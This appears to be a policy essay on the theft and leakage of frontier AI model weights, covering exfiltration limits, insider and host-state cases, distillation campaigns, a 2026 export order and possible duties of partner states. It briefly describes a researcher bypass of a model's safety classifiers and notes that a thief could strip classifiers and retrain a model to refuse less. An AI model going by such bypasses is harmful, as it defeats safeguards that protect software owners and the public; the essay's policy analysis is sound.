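A data centre can slow the theft of model weights by capping how fast data can leave over its network. Answers to users are mostly text, so 10,000 people who each receive 400 characters a second use only about 32 megabits per second. Under a cap at that level, a thief would need almost three days to send out a terabyte, and users would get no answers in the meantime. A thief who used only 1 percent of the capacity to avoid attention would need more than nine months, and by then the developer would probably have a better model. But the cap can't stop an employee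 from carrying out the weights on a drive, and a site that generates video needs a much higher cap.

Anyone who has the weights can also bypass many of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 products share an underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with strong safeguards, including separate AI systems ("classifiers") that block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A thief could run the stolen weights without the classifiers and retrain the model to refuse less.

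A thief still needs hardware to run stolen weights. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to run a one-terabyte model for a modest number of users. Running it for millions of people takes far more chips. Chip controls therefore limit the damage from a leak and are among the few measures that still work after one.

### Theft by insiders

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee involved confidential documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages, including details of the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced his conviction in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage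 counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding had founded a technology company in China and applied to a Chinese state talent programme. If prosecutors could not connect him with the Chinese state even with this evidence and an 11-day trial, Washington will seldom be able to connect a thief in a partner state with that state's ministers.

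Ding received a light sentence of a year less a day in total, although each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

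In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, a partner state. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. His nationality doesn't make his alleged acts those of Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi government could hardly have supervised an office in San Francisco.

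The closest parallel to a weights leak through partner states is a theft of hacking tools, which are also files. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight "zero-day exploits", methods of attacking software flaws that have no fix yet. The US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) announced sanctions over the theft on Matrix, a Russian broker that advertises to customers including the Russian government. The sanctions also covered Matrix's owner and an affiliated company in the UAE, Special Technology Services, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains.

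Washington thus treated this case much as it had treated Khan's network, penalising a company based in a partner state but not the state itself. That seems right on the public facts. Australia had no obvious way to prevent a theft from an American employer. The UAE might have looked more closely at a company registered there, and it could still search the company's offices and freeze its accounts. Neither step would recover the exploits, but investigators might learn who else had bought them. Software makers could also fix the flaws if they learned what they were, whereas no similar fix exists for a stolen model.

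### Break-ins and failures at a host

Outsiders have stolen weights from small companies. In October 2022 intruders copied the image-generating models of NovelAI, an American start-up, and the files soon circulated online. In early 2023 a hacker read employees' discussions on an internal OpenAI forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

Hackers often work through rented computers in countries that have nothing to do with the attack. A partner government can't be expected to know what runs on every rented machine, but it can make hacking a crime and keep an office that answers urgent foreign requests at any hour. Speed matters because hosting companies may, within weeks, delete their records of who rented a machine and where it sent data. If the partner orders the company to preserve those records on the same day it hears of the theft, investigators may at least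 find out where the stolen weights went. A partner that received such a request and let the records be deleted would be neglectful, even if nobody could prove it knew about the attack beforehand.

A host in the partner state poses a different problem because it holds the weights with the developer's permission. Developers put copies in foreign data centres to answer local users faster and to use the chips there, and the Gulf campuses could hold many copies. Each copy gives thieves another building and another set of employees to target.

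Two older leaks show how a legitimate recipient can lose control of a model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Mistral had watermarked that copy. A developer that gives each host a slightly different version of its weights can compare a leaked file with those versions to identify which host it came from. This method fails if the thief keeps the file private, and retraining the model may make the differences harder to detect.

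Responsibility for a hosted model falls mainly on the developer and the data centre's operator. The developer decides whether to encrypt the files and who holds the keys, while the operator decides who may enter the building. The partner government controls the law that lets an operator check its staff's backgrounds, the police who respond to a break-in, and its own intelligence services. The intelligence services are the most serious concern, since a government could order the operator to hand over the weights. Such an order would be an act of the state, whereas it is uncertain whether a trader's sale can be attributed to the state.

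### Open releases

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Their government may dislike this, but it isn't theft and breaks no promise. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The supply of chips is an obvious chokepoint.

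A partner government could prevent an open release only by requiring a licence to publish. The United States has no such requirement, and American constitutional law might not allow one. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include speech protections either way. Washington therefore has little basis for penalising a partner whose company publishes a model it trained itself.

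The United States has a stronger complaint if a company in a partner state publishes an American model that it had promised to keep private. The partner's courts can then award damages and order local websites to take the files down. Copies will remain elsewhere, as they did after Llama leaked, so a quick order is useful mainly because it shows other licensees that their promises will be enforced.

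### Distillation takes answers, not weights

A company can distil a model without obtaining its weights, although American officials often call distillation theft. The company collects the answers of a stronger model (the "teacher") and trains a weaker one (the "student") on them. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

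The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's models without permission. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about as many as a busy office worker might have in a few months, so individual accounts might not look suspicious. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, warned in April 2026 that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

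In September three American security agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies claimed that since late 2024 the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and platforms. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

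Distillation gives the student model its own weights and usually only some of the teacher's abilities. The developer can monitor the requests and close the accounts, which it can't do once a thief runs the model elsewhere. If some of the accounts belong to resellers in Singapore or Malaysia, the local government could require resellers to identify their customers and could prosecute those who lie to obtain access. But it would be unfair to hold that government responsible for requests it never saw, since the developer saw them all.

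### The control on weights and its removal

The United States briefly had a rule meant for leaks of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for certain unpublished model weights, listed as 4E091 in the American control list. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations in training. Running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 15,000 H100s would need about three months to perform that many.

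A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for the 18 allies in the rule's top tier and refusal for everyone else, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore, so a host there could have expected to receive a leading American model only under an exception or after overcoming that presumption. BIS could also have used the licence to demand particular security measures before the weights left the United States.

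The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms that Commerce never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that 4E091, the general licence requirement for closed weights, stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it. The removal is odd because the same rule lists the theft of algorithms as a danger. The rule partly addresses that danger by restricting the chips on which a Chinese company could run a stolen model, but it leaves developers without a general licence requirement written for closed weights.

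The Export Control Reform Act still lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS can also privately notify a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is-informed" letters have mostly concerned chips and chip-making equipment for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. For a public rule, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests using a temporary category that BIS keeps for items not yet on its control list.

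### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce used the first two of these powers on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that got it to identify flaws in software. Commerce's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, and it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

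On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Public access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic maintains that much weaker models could find the same flaws, though this claim rests on its own tests.

The order's legal basis is doubtful, mainly because BIS has long held that remote use is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer back without seeing the weights. Commerce might reply that a user can distil the answers, but under BIS's own rules, "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. Congress is also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that BIS lacks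 it. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

Handing over the weights themselves, by contrast, is probably a release of technology under the existing rules, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Commerce would therefore have a better case for a letter requiring a developer to get a licence before placing weights in a foreign data centre. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and other governments can't read its conditions.

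The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic still controlled every copy of the models. Once a copy had leaked, such an order could shut down Anthropic's service but not the stolen copy. The order also showed how strong a penalty losing access to hosted models could be. Washington could threaten to withhold the next model from a partner that had let one leak, much as it can hold back the next shipment of chips. But in June, hospitals and companies in every allied country lost access without warning, though their governments had done nothing wrong. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no other department had needed to review the order. Partners have reason to want a slower and more public procedure.

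### Prosecution and extradition

American prosecutors can bring several charges for a theft of weights. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government, which they failed to do in Ding's case. Ordinary trade-secret theft doesn't require that intent. It also covers a theft carried out abroad if an act furthering it took place in the United States.

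Hackers can also face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The law is less useful against insiders because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break it merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. Prosecutors might therefore have to bring trade-secret charges instead against an engineer whose job includes handling weights.

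Information must also be secret to qualify as a trade secret. If the thief posts the weights publicly, prosecutors can still charge the thief, but people who download the file a month later are much harder to pursue.

Requests for a partner's help should face fewer legal obstacles in cases of leaked weights than in chip cases. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Singapore and most other countries, so the dual criminality requirement is usually easy to meet. Taking a trade secret is less certain to meet it, because some countries leave that to civil lawsuits.

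Extradition depends on where the suspect is. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Brazil doesn't hand over its native-born citizens. The United States has no extradition treaty with Indonesia, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. According to Constantin (2026), a court filing shows that Alfozan, the charged OpenAI engineer, had a one-way ticket out of the United States. A suspect who reached a country without a treaty could stay there unless its government chose to help.

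When prosecution fails, sanctions can sometimes be used instead. The sanctions against the Russian exploit broker were the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. According to IIPLA's *U.S. Government Implements First Economic Sanctions Targeting Foreign Trade Secret Theft*, the act covers foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. A Chinese company that knowingly ran a stolen model would probably qualify. It could lose customers and bank accounts under sanctions, but it would still have the model.

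### How well developers protect weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states' highest-priority operations. It expected the top level to take years to reach and to require help from national security agencies. The levels are now more useful as history than as a measure of danger, because RAND assumed human attackers. Anthropic says only the most skilled human experts can still match the AI model Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws. A criminal group with a similar model could attempt break-ins that once required a much more skilled team.

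Anthropic described its defences in some detail in May 2025. It had more than a hundred security measures, including limits on outbound data and a rule that a second person must approve access to weights. It did not claim that these would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that targeted the company specifically. Developers disclose few details that would help an attacker, so outsiders can't say with confidence which of RAND's levels any of them meets today.

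The OpenAI case is a small piece of recent evidence about security at American labs. The recorder was in the conference room for about two days before staff found it, and the room had no security camera at the time. OpenAI identified a suspect within days, and companies don't keep their weights in conference rooms. Still, an employee with no authority to enter an executive room was apparently able to plant a device there. Washington should name the security measures it wants from a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. It can't fairly require the data centre to be "as secure as an American lab" when nobody outside the labs knows how secure that is.

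### What a host state could owe

A partner that wants American models on its territory could fairly accept some duties beforehand, ideally in the same agreement that covers its chips. It would promise not to order operators to hand over weights and not to let its intelligence services take them. It would make theft of trade secrets a crime, allow operators to check the backgrounds of staff who work near the servers, and let inspectors test the sites. The developer would encrypt the weights and keep the keys, and the partner shouldn't be held responsible for a leak that encryption would have prevented.

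A partner state's most useful duty is to report a suspected leak quickly, perhaps within 24 hours. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to look for them and warn the companies whose software is at risk before the thief attacks. A partner that expects a severe penalty for any leak has reason to stay silent, which would delay those warnings. Washington should therefore treat concealing a leak as far worse than the leak itself.

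Penalties after a leak are also a poor incentive for security because leaks are rare and hard to detect. Suppose better security costs a partner $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a detected leak from 2 percent to 1 percent. The penalty for a leak would have to exceed $2 billion before the spending paid for itself. If inspectors instead tested the site every year, and the same spending cut the chance of failing from 60 percent to 10 percent, a loss of just over $40 million for failing would be enough. The United States could impose that loss before any weights leaked by pausing deliveries of new models until the site passed.

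A late penalty for chip diversion can still stop more servers from being diverted. After a weight leak, the thief already has the whole model, so the case for penalising the partner state depends on what that state might do with the next one. If a careless operator lost the weights and the government reported it at once, Washington should move American models to a safer site and not penalise the government. If the government's own intelligence service took the weights, American developers should not place weights in that country again until the people responsible have left their posts and inspectors can enter without notice.
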